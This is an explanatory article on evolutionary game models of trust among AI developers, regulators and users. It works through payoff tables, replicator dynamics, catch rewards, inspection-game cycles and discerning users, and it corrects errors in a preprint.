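# Evolutionary game models of trust between AI developers, regulators and users

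## The players, their payoffs and how strategies spread

Evolutionary game models of AI governance are mathematical models of how three groups influence one another: the developers who make AI systems, the regulators who police the developers, and the users who decide whether to adopt the systems. Each member of a group follows one of a few strategies, such as "build safely" or "do not enforce", and receives a payoff that depends on what the other groups do. Strategies with higher payoffs spread because people and organisations copy peers who do better. Researchers use the models to work out which combinations of behaviour last, and in particular whether safe development can last when nobody acts out of public spirit. Much of the work comes from one collaboration around The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England.

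Users gain from a safe AI system but usually cannot see whether a given system is safe. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) gives the example of a sales chatbot that recommends one product over another on a shop's website. The customer cannot tell whether the product suits them or whether the shop has a deal with the manufacturer. Safety work takes time and money, and a developer who skips it can get to market sooner. A regulator could catch developers who do this, but that is expensive too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), whose three-group model is the starting point for much of the later work, notes that evaluating the largest AI models takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and that public institutions have to compete for both with the companies they want to assess. If users come to expect unsafe products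 and stay away, developers lose sales and everyone goes without the benefits.

### Why the regulators have interests of their own

Alalawi and colleagues give regulators a profit motive because governments may delegate enforcement to others, such as private audit firms. Delegation can save public money, but it creates a principal-agent problem, in which the agent (the auditor) has different aims from the principal (the government), and the principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort.

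Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed this kind of delegation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would license several private regulators, who would compete to sell their services to the AI companies they regulate. A regulator paid by the firms it is meant to restrain has an incentive to be lenient. Clark and Hadfield therefore propose, both there and in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that a regulator should keep its licence only if it shows that its methods achieve outcomes the government has set in advance. In banking, for instance, the government might set thresholds for access to credit. How well this safeguard works depends on how well the government can measure those outcomes.

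Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled what happens when that ability is weak. Their private regulators choose between high-quality work, which has a good chance of detecting unsafe AI, and low-quality work, which has none. Good tools and staff cost more than the extra revenue they bring in, so without government intervention the regulators choose low quality, even if they are not corrupt. A flat payment for each company regulated changes nothing if the government cannot tell the two kinds of regulator apart, because both collect the payment and the low-quality regulator still has lower costs.

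### From developer races to three populations

Earlier evolutionary models had no such regulators. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race among developers to be first to dominate some field with AI. A developer who takes safety precautions gives up some payoff and moves at speed 1. A developer who skips them moves at a faster speed s but has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When the race is short and the prize large, developers as a group do better by being safe if p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but developers who copy successful rivals end up choosing safety only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, those thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, copying leads developers to skip precautions, which leaves the group worse off.

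In that race model, regulation is a fixed chance in each round that an unsafe developer is exposed and loses that round's payoff. The model has no regulators who choose whether to look for unsafe behaviour, or users who choose whether to buy. Bova and colleagues extended it to include regulators who make choices, but they also left out users.

The case for adding users came partly from a more discursive 2023 article, *The stuff we swim in*. In it, Powers, Linnyk and colleagues argued against what they saw as the standard picture of AI governance, a triangle of regulator, developer and AI system. In that picture, the regulator certifies the system, and users trust it because they trust the people who made and certified it. Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, who also co-wrote the article, had called this "proxy trust" in an earlier paper. Powers and colleagues call the triangle a "fairy-tale model"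 because developers and regulators can both have objectives that don't benefit the user. They add that lawmaking is slow and that firms with much to gain look for loopholes. They cite the CumEx affair, a European tax scandal in which the authorities detected the loopholes only once people were already exploiting them.

The article accepts that regulation works where technology is fairly settled, and cites the link between compulsory vehicle inspections and road accidents. It concludes that regulation alone will not produce *justified* trust, and that users also need independent sources of judgement, above all the media and universities, and enough education to use them. It supports its claims with a handful of examples and an analogy with physics, so it is more useful as a reason to model regulators as interested parties than as evidence about how often regulation fails.

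Alalawi and colleagues, including Powers and Han, turned part of the argument into equations in *Trust AI Regulation?*, published online in *Applied Mathematics and Computation* in 2025. Their model keeps the simple layout of the triangle but drops the assumption that regulators do their job. It leaves out the media and universities. It also treats the cost of safety and the danger of unsafe AI as constants, whereas Powers and colleagues argue that AI now changes too fast to treat technology as fixed. The subject is still young. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the joint evolution of AI firms, users and regulators as one of six research directions to pursue.

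### The payoff table

In each game, one user meets one developer and one regulator. The user trusts and adopts the AI system (T) or does not (N). The developer complies with the safety rules (C, for "cooperate") or makes an unsafe product (D, for "defect"). The regulator enforces the rules (C) or is lax (D). A three-letter code gives the choices in the order user, developer, regulator, so TDC means the user adopts the system, the developer makes an unsafe product and the regulator enforces the rules.

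Eight quantities determine the payoffs. The table below gives the values that Alalawi and colleagues use when the cost of regulation is low, except for ε. The two values for ε come from *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), which puts language models into the same game.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | User's benefit from adopting safe AI | 4 |
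| ε | Fraction of b_U that a user gets from unsafe AI (negative if it does net harm) | −0.1 or 0.2 |
| b_P | Developer's benefit when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | Extra cost of developing safely | 0.5 |
| u | Penalty on an unsafe developer who meets an enforcing regulator | 1.5 |
| b_R | Regulator's income when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | Cost of enforcing | 0.5 |
| v | Regulator's cost of administering a punishment | 0.5 |

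Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the regulator's income from adoption, b_R, could come from taxes on the sale of AI products, or from government budgets for regulation that grow as more people use AI.

Alalawi and colleagues combine these quantities as follows.

| State | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| TCD | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| TDC | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
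| TDD | εb_U | b_P | b_R |
| NCC | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
| NCD | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| NDC | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| NDD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In TCC, the outcome that governments want, the payoffs calculated from the table are 4 for the user, 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for the developer and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for the regulator. If the developer cuts corners while the other two carry on as before, the outcome is TDC. The developer saves the 0.5 cost of safety but pays the penalty of 1.5, and ends with 2.5. The regulator bears the cost of punishing as well as the cost of enforcing, and gets 3. The user gets −0.4 if ε is −0.1, or 0.8 if ε is 0.2. A developer who expects users to adopt and regulators to enforce therefore does best to be safe, because cutting corners lowers its payoff by 1.

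When the regulator is lax, the unsafe developer now earns more than the safe one, keeping the full 4 (TDD) while the safe developer still earns 3.5 (TCD). The regulator also earns 4 in both states, more than it ever earns by enforcing. It receives b_R whenever a user adopts, however well it regulates, so b_R gives it no reason to enforce. Alalawi and colleagues then add a reward for catching unsafe developers.

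The table makes some strong simplifications. An enforcing regulator catches every unsafe developer whose product a user adopts, whereas the high-quality regulators in Bova and colleagues' model sometimes miss one. Treating u as an average penalty softens this assumption, so that a fine of 3 imposed half the time counts as 1.5. An unsafe developer whom nobody adopts pays no penalty, while a safe developer pays for safety even when it sells nothing. Users' reluctance to adopt therefore hurts both kinds of developer, since each loses b_P and the safe one is left with a negative payoff.

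### Three things called trust

In this table, trusting means adopting. Alalawi and colleagues describe T as a combination of trust in the regulator and trust in the developer, but the payoffs depend only on whether the user adopts the product. When ε is 0.2, a user who is certain that every product is unsafe still earns 0.8 by adopting and nothing by abstaining, so that user counts as "trusting" a developer they know is cutting corners. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Han and Powers, object that such models conflate trust with adoption, when trust is only one influence on adoption.

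Trust can also mean relying on a regulator's record. In a second version of their model, Alalawi and colleagues let users see how regulators have behaved, and replace the trusting user with one who adopts AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. They call this conditional trust, and users who practise it "discerning". It resembles the proxy trust that Powers and colleagues describe, except that a discerning user withdraws trust from a regulator who lacks a good reputation.

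The last meaning of trust is reduced checking. Han, Perret and Powers start from the sociological idea that trust is a mental shortcut which spares people the work of verifying everything, and they formalise it for two players who meet repeatedly. The trusting player begins by checking the partner's behaviour in every round and responding in kind. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, the player cooperates and checks only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to checking every round. Bashir and colleagues apply this definition to users and developers. The definition is useful because an observer can measure trust by recording whether someone verifies a chatbot's answers or looks up how regulators audited the system.

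A user can easily trust an AI system in one of these senses but not another. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but verifies each answer shows trust by adopting it, but not by the checking measure. Someone who never checks may be relying on a regulator's reputation, or may not care. A result about "user trust" from one of these models therefore does not necessarily apply to another.

### Imitation and the replicator equation

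Classical game theory usually assumes that players are fully rational and have complete information. Evolutionary game theory doesn't require players to understand the whole game. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, an individual occasionally compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer, and the better the peer is doing, the more likely the individual is to switch to the peer's strategy.

Players imitate only members of their own group, so the model has three separate populations. A user can learn from another user that a product was worth having, but has no use for a regulator's strategy, and a payoff of 4 to a user isn't comparable to a payoff of 4 to a regulator. Game theorists call such games asymmetric because the players differ in what they can do and what they earn. The populations still affect each other, since every payoff in the table depends on the choices of all three players.

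The assumption that there are many regulators who copy one another fits a market of private auditors fairly well, but it fits a single national authority much less well because such an authority has few peers to imitate. There are also few developers at the frontier of AI. Alalawi and colleagues use 100 members for each population in their stochastic simulations.

In a very large population chance averages out, and imitation leads to the replicator equation, a connection that *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) credits with much of the success of evolutionary game theory. According to this equation, a strategy's share of its population grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average. Let x be the share of users who adopt, and let f_T and f_N be the average payoffs of adopting and of not adopting. The average over all users is x·f_T +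 (1 − x)·f_N. Subtracting that from f_T leaves (1 − x)(f_T − f_N), and so the equation for two strategies is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_T − f_N).

The difference in payoffs determines the direction of change, and the factor x(1 − x) sets its pace. This factor is largest when the population is evenly split and falls to zero when everyone acts alike, because there is then nobody different to copy.

Write y for the share of developers who are safe and z for the share of regulators who enforce. Averaging over the rows of the payoff table gives the three differences that drive the model:

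- Users, adopting minus not adopting: b_U[y + ε(1 − y)]
- Developers, safe minus unsafe: −c_P + uxz
- Regulators, enforcing minus lax: −c_R − x(1 − y)v

The preprint's general formula for a regulator's average payoff has z in one place where y belongs. This error does not affect the difference given here, which follows from the table.

Suppose that 80% of users adopt, half of developers are safe and 80% of regulators enforce, with ε = −0.1 and the other values as above. The payoff from adopting is then higher than from not adopting by 4 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 1.8, and the payoff from safe development is higher than from unsafe development by −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46. The payoff from enforcing is lower than from being lax by 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Multiplying each difference by its factor of the form x(1 − x) gives rates of change of 0.288, 0.115 and −0.112. After 0.1 units of time, adoption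 has risen from 80% to 82.9% and safe development from 50% to about 51.2%, while enforcement has fallen from 80% to 78.9%. More developers are becoming safe because enough regulators enforce, but regulators are giving up enforcement at the same time. Safe development keeps its advantage only while xz stays above c_P/u, which is one third here.

The exact form of the equation depends on how individuals copy strategies. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* derives the standard replicator equation from one random process of strategy change and an "adjusted" version from another. The adjusted version also divides by a term that depends on the population's average payoff. With a single population, this division only changes how fast strategies spread. With separate populations, whose averages differ, it can change the outcome. *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) works through a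 classic two-population game in which the standard equation produces endless oscillation and the adjusted one produces a steady mix. Predictions of cycles or mixed populations are therefore more sensitive to the choice of equation than predictions that everyone in each group ends up acting alike, because dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of a payoff difference.

### When a state is stable

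A state is stable if the populations return to it after a small disturbance, such as a few developers trying a different strategy. The easiest states to test are the eight in which everyone in each population uses the same strategy. Each corresponds to a row of the payoff table. In state TCC, for example, all users adopt, all developers are safe and all regulators enforce. These states are called corners because they are the corners of a cube with axes x, y and z.

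To test whether a corner is stable, one can take each population separately and compare the payoff of a single member who switches strategy with the payoff of the rest of that population, while everyone else keeps their current strategy. If the switcher earns less, nobody copies the new strategy and it dies out. If the switcher earns more, others copy it and the population moves away from the corner. The corner is stable when switching lowers the member's payoff in all three populations, which is also the definition of a strict Nash equilibrium in classical game theory. If the payoffs are exactly equal, the test is inconclusive and further analysis is needed.

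NDD, the state with no adoption, unsafe developers and lax regulators, is stable when ε is −0.1 because anyone who switches strategy does worse. A user who adopts gets −0.4, while the others get 0. A developer who switches to safe development pays 0.5 for safety and sells nothing, and a regulator who starts to enforce pays 0.5 and has nobody to catch. The size of the loss also determines how quickly the population returns to NDD. If 1% of users start to adopt, their share falls to about 0.67% after one unit of time, ignoring the even smaller effects of changes in the other groups.

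At TCC, users adopt, developers are safe and regulators enforce. A user who stops adopting lowers their payoff from 4 to 0, and a developer who becomes unsafe lowers theirs from 3.5 to 2.5. But a regulator who stops enforcing raises theirs from 3.5 to 4, so other regulators begin to copy that regulator and the populations leave TCC.

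## Equilibrium analysis of regulators with and without rewards

Regulators gain by giving up enforcement at every mix of strategies, not only at TCC. Enforcing costs them c_R in every meeting, plus v in the share x(1 − y) of meetings where there is an unsafe developer to punish, and nothing in the baseline model offsets these costs. Their payoff difference is therefore

−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

This is negative for every possible x and y. With the values used so far, it lies between −1 and −0.5 and is lowest when every user adopts and every developer is unsafe, which is when enforcement would do the most good. Enforcement dies out from any starting mix that includes some lax regulators.

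### Why a larger penalty does not help

The penalty u does not appear in the difference between regulators' payoffs for enforcing and not enforcing. Raising it lowers the share of enforcing regulators needed to give safe development the higher payoff, but enforcement eventually falls below that share too. Suppose that all users adopt and 80% of regulators initially enforce. Calculations from the published payoffs show that with u = 1.5, safe development keeps its advantage until the share of enforcing regulators drops below one third, which takes between 2.1 and 4.2 units of time, depending on how many developers are unsafe. Raising the penalty tenfold to 15 lowers the critical share to one thirtieth, which enforcement reaches after 4.8 to 9.5 units, a little more than twice as long.

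Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments cannot reach TCC if they cannot distinguish regulators who do their job from those who cut corners, however severe the punishment for developers. This result depends on regulators being able to choose whether to enforce. If every regulator had to enforce, TCC would be stable whenever u exceeded c_P.

Once enforcement has gone, a safe developer earns c_P less than an unsafe one, and safe development dies out as well. Users are left to choose between unsafe AI and none, so the outcome depends on the sign of ε:

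- If ε is positive, users adopt unsafe AI and the populations settle at TDD. With ε = 0.2, users get 0.8 instead of the 4 they would get at TCC. Developers and regulators each get 4, which is 0.5 more than at TCC, so neither group has a reason to want a change.
- If ε is negative, nobody adopts and the populations settle at NDD, where everyone gets 0. Developers and regulators each lose the 3.5 they would have earned at TCC. A regulator who started to enforce would not win any of it back, because in this version of the model users do not respond to what regulators do.

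### A reward for each catch

The first remedy that Alalawi and colleagues try is a payment, b_fo, to an enforcing regulator who catches an unsafe developer. Buscemi and colleagues specify that governments would pay it. Subtracting the cost of administering the punishment gives the net catch reward, R = b_fo − v, and the gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)R.

In their numerical examples, Alalawi and colleagues set R to 1.5, which means a payment of 2 if v is 0.5. A regulator in state TDC then earns 4 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 5, compared with 4 for a lax one. Enforcement gives the higher payoff when x(1 − y) is above c_R/R, which is one third here, so users must be adopting unsafe products in more than a third of meetings. If R is smaller than c_R, enforcement never gives the higher payoff and the baseline results still hold.

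The next table applies the stability test to all eight corners. Each entry is the calculated change in payoff for a single member who switches strategy. Where an entry has two figures, the first is for ε = −0.1 and the second for ε = 0.2.

| State | User switches | Developer switches | Regulator switches | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | −4 | −1 | +0.5 | No |
| TCD | −4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
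| TDC | +0.4 or −0.8 | +1 | −1 | No |
| TDD | +0.4 or −0.8 | −0.5 | +1 | No |
| NCC | +4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | No |
| NCD | +4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| NDC | −0.4 or +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.5 | No |
| NDD | −0.4 or +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Only if ε is negative |

The reward makes TDD, where the baseline model ends up when ε is positive, unstable, because a regulator who starts to enforce there gains 1. But all four states with safe development are also unstable, and a larger reward would not change that. When every developer is safe, regulators catch nobody and never collect the reward, so they save c_R by becoming lax. Developers then save c_P by becoming unsafe. Paying every enforcing regulator more than c_R, whether or not they catch anyone, would make TCC stable, but the government would have to tell enforcing regulators from lax ones when neither has caught anybody.

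The March 2024 preprint wrongly lists TCD as stable when ε is negative and c_P is below u, which would mean that safe development could last without enforcement. Alalawi and colleagues test each corner by calculating three eigenvalues, the rates at which a small group of switchers would grow in each population. All three must be negative for the corner to be stable. At TCD the developers' eigenvalue is c_P, which is positive because a developer who switches to unsafe development saves the cost of safety and meets no regulator who would punish it. The preprint uses this eigenvalue to rule out TCD when ε is positive, but ε has no effect on what a developer earns, so the eigenvalue also rules out TCD when ε is negative.

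Alalawi and colleagues had not posted a revised preprint by August 2025, a month after the journal version came out online. The journal abstract repeats the preprint's claim about rewards, that some safe development and trust will evolve if the technology is "not too risky". That claim can hold even if TCD is unstable, because safe development can also persist as part of a cycle.

### The cycle at full adoption

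When ε is positive, even unsafe AI is better for users than none, so adoption rises towards 100%. At full adoption (x = 1), the gain from safe development is −c_P + uz and the gain from enforcing is −c_R + (1 − y)R. Suppose c_P = 0.5, u = 1.5, c_R = 0.5 and R = 1.5. Developers are then indifferent between safe and unsafe development when one third of regulators enforce (z = 1/3), and regulators are indifferent to enforcing when two thirds of developers are safe (y = 2/3).

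Away from that balance, the shares of safe developers and enforcing regulators rise and fall in a cycle. If fewer than two thirds of developers are safe, regulators catch enough unsafe ones for enforcement to spread. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, safe development spreads too. When more than two thirds of developers are safe, regulators catch few unsafe ones and start to give up enforcement. When fewer than a third still enforce, developers go back to cutting corners, and the cycle repeats.

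Outside AI governance, this is a well-known problem called the inspection game, in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to look for it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, analyse it independently of the Teesside group. Their equations match the catch-reward model at full adoption if the gain from crime is c_P, the punishment is u, the cost of inspection is c_R and the reward for a detection is R. They show that one quantity never changes as the populations move. For two populations of equal size, in the notation used here, it is

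z^(c_P) · (1 − z)^(u − c_P) · (1 − y)^(c_R) · y^(R − c_R).

Because this quantity stays constant, the populations move around a closed loop determined by their starting mix. If half of developers are safe and half of regulators enforce at the start, the formula implies that safe development swings between 43% and 86%, and enforcement between 14% and 57%. If both shares start at 10%, safe development swings between 7% and 99.5%, and enforcement between 0.5% and 93%. A very small loop takes about 19 units of time.

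The preprint calls this motion a "stable limit cycle", as do Ishikawa and Fontanari in their abstract. A limit cycle is a single loop that attracts nearby paths, so the populations return to it after a disturbance. These equations instead produce a family of nested loops, none of which attracts its neighbours. If a budget cut suddenly halves the number of enforcing regulators, the populations move to a different loop and stay there, with larger or smaller swings depending on when the cut comes. This lack of attraction also makes the result fragile, since the "adjusted" replicator equation can turn endless oscillation into a steady mix in a similar two-population game.

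In one of the preprint's simulations, with ε = 0.01 and all three shares starting at 10%, the populations reach TCC and then TCD. They can spend a long time near TCD before leaving it. If 0.5% of developers are unsafe and no regulator enforces, the replicator equation gives about 10.6 units of time before half of developers are unsafe. Anyone who looked only at that period could easily conclude that developers had become permanently safe.

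### What the reward and the penalty change on average

Every loop has the same averages. Dividing the regulators' equation by z(1 − z) gives

d/dt ln[z/(1 − z)] = −c_R + (1 − y)R.

Over one complete loop z returns to its starting value, so both sides of the equation add up to zero, and the average share of unsafe developers must be c_R/R. The same steps applied to the developers' equation give an average share of enforcing regulators of c_P/u. Here, on average, two thirds of developers are safe and one third of regulators enforce.

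With ε = 0.2, users earn a calculated average of 2.93, compared with 0.8 in the baseline model and 4 if every developer were safe. Regulators earn an average of 4, the same as if they never enforced. The government pays the reward of 2 in one ninth of meetings, an average of 0.22 per meeting, which just covers what regulators spend on enforcement and punishment.

The formulas also show whether a policy would raise average safety. A tenfold increase in the penalty, from 1.5 to 15, leaves the average share of safe developers at two thirds and reduces the average share of enforcing regulators from one third to one thirtieth. Ishikawa and Fontanari call the equivalent result for crime the central paradox of the inspection game. A heavier punishment makes crime less attractive, so fewer inspectors are needed to deter it, and inspection declines until crime is as attractive as before.

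To increase safe development, the government has to lower c_R/R, either by making enforcement cheaper or by paying more for each catch. If c_R stays at 0.5, an average of 95% safe developers would require R = 10, and no finite reward would raise the average to 100%. At R = 10, the payment for a catch would be 10.5, more than twice what the regulator earns from adoption. If R stays at 1.5 instead, the cost of enforcement would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.075 to reach the same 95%.

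Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that the penalty regains its effect in finite populations, where chance matters. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy one another but never try a strategy that has disappeared from their group, so chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each group. Crime almost always disappeared when the penalty was very large or only slightly above the gain from crime, and it was most likely to survive at penalties in between.

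This result offers little reassurance about AI. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, the probability of switching strategy depends on the payoff gain divided by the largest gain available to anyone in either population. A very large penalty therefore makes inspectors slow to stop inspecting, and Ishikawa and Fontanari say that their result for large penalties depends on that slowness. Regulators with budgets to protect would not obviously react more slowly because fines for developers had risen. In the model, crime also cannot return once the last criminal has reformed, because people change strategy only by copying others, whereas a developer can think of cutting corners without copying anyone.

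### How risky is "too risky"?

Alalawi and colleagues do not put a number on "not too risky" in their abstract, but the averages provide one. Over a complete loop, a user who adopts gains an average of

b_U[(1 − c_R/R) + ε·c_R/R].

Users' average gain from adopting is positive when ε is above 1 − R/c_R, which is −2 with the values used here. The calculated gain is 2.53 when ε is −0.1, 1.33 when ε is −1 and zero when ε is −2. Because two thirds of developers are safe, users can gain on average even if an unsafe product harms them more than a safe one benefits them. The same threshold determines whether the cycle persists when a few users refuse to adopt. If ε is above it, the share of these users shrinks with each loop, and if ε is below it, their share grows until adoption collapses.

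An ε above the threshold is not enough to establish adoption, because NDD is also stable whenever ε is negative. Alalawi and colleagues ran simulations with all three shares starting at either 10% or 50%. With ε = −0.5, starting at 50% led to the cycle and starting at 10% led to NDD. With ε = −1, both starts led to NDD, although −1 is well above the threshold of −2.

The payoff differences explain these results. When all three shares start at 10% and ε is −0.5, nine out of ten products are unsafe and a user who adopts loses 1.4 on average. Developers do better by being unsafe because adopted products rarely face enforcement, and regulators do better by being lax because there are too few adopted products to inspect. All three shares fall, which further weakens the incentives to adopt, develop safely and enforce. When the shares start at 50%, a user who adopts gains 1 on average, and adoption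 grows quickly enough to make both safety and enforcement worthwhile.

With ε = −1 and all three shares starting at 50%, users are indifferent at first, but safe development and enforcement each have a payoff 0.125 lower than the alternative. The share of safe developers falls below half, and users begin to leave. If 99% of users had adopted at the start, with the other two shares still at 50%, the same equations would lead to the cycle, because safe development and enforcement would both have higher payoffs than their alternatives from the beginning and users would have a reason to stay.

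There is also one mix at which all three groups are indifferent, so that nothing changes. Setting the three payoff differences to zero gives

- x = c_R(1 − ε)/R
- y = −ε/(1 − ε)
- z = c_P·R/[u·c_R(1 − ε)].

The preprint's formula for z, the share of regulators enforcing, omits c_R. With ε = −0.5, the correct values are one half of users adopting, one third of developers safe and two thirds of regulators enforcing. The preprint's formula puts enforcement at one third, but safe developers would then earn 0.25 less than unsafe ones, so the mix would not be an equilibrium. This state also requires b_fo to be larger than v, since otherwise x would be negative, but the preprint says b_fo must be smaller.

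This state is a saddle: the populations approach it from some directions and move away from it in others. At ε = −0.5 its calculated eigenvalues are 0.63, −0.21 and −0.41. A small deviation in the direction corresponding to the positive eigenvalue doubles about every 1.1 units of time. More adoption raises the payoffs from safety and enforcement, and more safe developers attract more users, so an initial advantage grows. An initial shortfall also grows and leads towards NDD.

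The adoption level at the saddle rises as unsafe AI becomes more harmful, from 37% when ε is −0.1 to 67% when ε is −1, and reaches 100% at the threshold of −2. A successful start also depends on the shares of safe developers and enforcing regulators, so these figures are only approximate minimums. Still, they show that the reward works best where many people already use AI. If only 1% of users adopt AI, R must exceed 50 for regulators to gain from enforcing, even when every developer is unsafe.

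## Equilibrium analysis of users who judge the regulator

Regulators earn nothing from a catch reward once every developer is safe, so the reward cannot hold the populations at TCC. Alalawi and colleagues therefore propose discerning users as a second remedy. Their model assumes that a regulator's reputation always correctly shows whether it enforces, and that users who are not discerning never adopt.

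The payoffs from meeting a discerning user are as follows. A user who never adopts produces the same payoffs as before.

| Developer's choice | Regulator's choice | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Safe | Lax | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R + R |
| Unsafe | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rows with a lax regulator are new. A lax regulator now gets nothing instead of b_R, because it drives discerning users away. A safe developer that meets a lax regulator also loses, because it pays 0.5 for safety and sells nothing.

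The rows with an enforcing regulator are the same as in the catch-reward model. Discerning users judge the regulator, not the product, so their caution does not protect them from an unsafe product that an enforcing regulator has penalised.

In this version x is the share of discerning users, and the T in a state code stands for a discerning user. Adoption takes place only in the share xz of meetings, where a discerning user meets an enforcing regulator. The three payoff differences are:

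- Users, discerning minus never adopting: b_U·z[y + ε(1 − y)]
- Developers, safe minus unsafe: −c_P + uxz
- Regulators, enforcing minus lax: −c_R + b_R·x + x(1 − y)R

The developers' difference is unchanged, but the regulators' difference gains the term b_R·x, the income that a regulator keeps by enforcing. Unlike the catch reward, this income does not shrink as developers become safe.

### When safe development is stable

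At TCC, a user who stops adopting loses b_U. A developer who becomes unsafe saves c_P but loses u, and a regulator who becomes lax saves c_R but loses b_R. TCC is therefore stable exactly when u exceeds c_P and b_R exceeds c_R. With the low-cost values, switching lowers the user's payoff by 4, the developer's by 1 and the regulator's by 3.5. If 1% of regulators become lax, the lax share falls to about 0.03% after one unit of time.

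The catch reward does not appear in either condition because there are no unsafe developers to catch at TCC, so the government also pays nothing for it there. Alalawi and colleagues omit the stability analysis for this version because they say it resembles the analysis of the catch-reward model. The algebra is similar, but this version has a stable state with safe developers, which the catch-reward model lacks.

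The result that depends on the condition on b_R holds only if a regulator loses its own income when users avoid the products it oversees. A private auditor who charges a fee for each product sold does lose income this way. But if b_R comes from a general tax on AI sales that the government divides equally among regulators, a lax regulator keeps nearly all of its income as long as its peers keep adoption high.

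Reputations do not have to be very accurate to keep regulators enforcing. Suppose users always recognise an enforcing regulator but mistake a lax one for an enforcing one with probability h. A regulator who becomes lax at TCC then still receives h·b_R on average, so enforcing gives a higher payoff as long as h is below 1 − c_R/b_R. With c_R = 0.5 and b_R = 4, this holds if users misjudge lax regulators less than 87.5% of the time.

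In the high-cost case that Alalawi and colleagues examine, enforcement costs a regulator more (c_R = 5) than it earns from adoption (4). An enforcing regulator at TCC then gets −1 and a lax one gets 0, whatever the catch reward. With ε = 0.2 and no catch reward, enforcement dies out and discerning users do not adopt AI. They earn 0, less than the 0.8 that users in the baseline model got from unsafe AI.

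A large enough catch reward turns this high-cost case into another cycle. If ε is positive, the share of discerning users rises towards 100%, and regulators then gain from enforcing when the share of unsafe developers is above (c_R − b_R)/R. By the same averaging as in the catch-reward model, this threshold is also the average share of unsafe developers over a cycle. With R = 1.5, the threshold is two thirds, and on average one third of regulators enforce.

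### How many discerning users it takes

Stability at TCC does not say whether the populations will get there. Suppose that all developers are unsafe and nearly all regulators are lax. Setting y to 0 in the regulators' difference shows that enforcement spreads when

x > c_R/(b_R + R).

With no catch reward (b_fo = 0), R is −v, or −0.5, because each punishment lowers the regulator's payoff by v. At c_R = 0.5, the threshold share of discerning users is 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. A catch reward of 2 would lower it to 9%. At c_R = 5, no share of discerning users is enough unless b_R + R is above 5, which requires b_fo above 1.5, and even at b_fo = 2 the threshold is 91%.

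Developers get a higher payoff from safe development when xz is above c_P/u. If all regulators enforce, this requires more than a third of users to be discerning.

If ε is positive, passing the 14% threshold is enough to reach TCC in the replicator equation. Discerning users earn more than abstainers whenever any regulator enforces, so their share keeps growing. Enforcement spreads as their share grows, and safe development follows once xz exceeds one third.

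Harmful AI makes the start much harder, because early discerning users trust enforcing regulators while most products are still unsafe. With ε = −0.1 they lose money until more than one eleventh of developers are safe, and some of them give up before developers respond. How many are needed can be calculated for the favourable case in which every regulator already enforces. The quantity

−c_P·ln x − (u − c_P)·ln(1 − x) − εb_U·ln y + b_U·ln(1 − y)

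then stays constant as users and developers adjust. Starts that lead to TCC are separated from starts that lead to the collapse of adoption by the path through x = c_P/u and y = −ε/(1 − ε), where both groups are indifferent. If 1% of developers are safe at the start, that path lies at x = 74%. If 5% are safe, it lies at 48%. Both figures are far above 14%, although an unsafe product does only slight harm in this example.

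Raising the penalty u from 1.5 to 15 helps here. With 1% of developers safe at the start, the calculated share falls from 74% to about 10%, which is below what regulators need to keep enforcing. A larger penalty left average safety unchanged in the catch-reward model, but regulators who depend on discerning users have no reason to stop enforcing as developers become safer.

### Why a state without enforcement can persist

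When no regulator enforces, discerning users behave like users who never adopt. Both earn 0, so imitation favours neither, and every mix of the two is a rest point as long as developers are unsafe and regulators are lax.

Below the 14% threshold, these resting points are stable against small disturbances. If 5% of users are discerning, a regulator who starts to enforce loses 0.5 and gains only 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175, because few users notice, so other regulators do not copy it. A developer who becomes safe loses 0.5 and is almost certain to meet a lax regulator. Users have no reason to become discerning while no regulator is worth trusting. The populations can therefore stay in this state under the same costs, penalties and incomes that make TCC stable.

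The trap is weaker when unsafe AI is still useful. If ε is 0.2, discerning users gain 0.8 per adopted product each time a few regulators experiment with enforcement, and their share rises a little before enforcement fades. Repeated experiments can push the share past 14%. If ε is −0.1, discerning users lose 0.4 per adopted product in each experiment, and their share falls.

A government could use a temporary catch reward to escape the trap. With 5% of users discerning and all developers unsafe, enforcement is profitable if R is above 6, which means a payment of more than 6.5 per catch. The government could withdraw the payment after the populations reached TCC. For harmful AI, the reward alone would not be enough because it does not help the users who lose money in the meantime.

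### Would users choose to be discerning?

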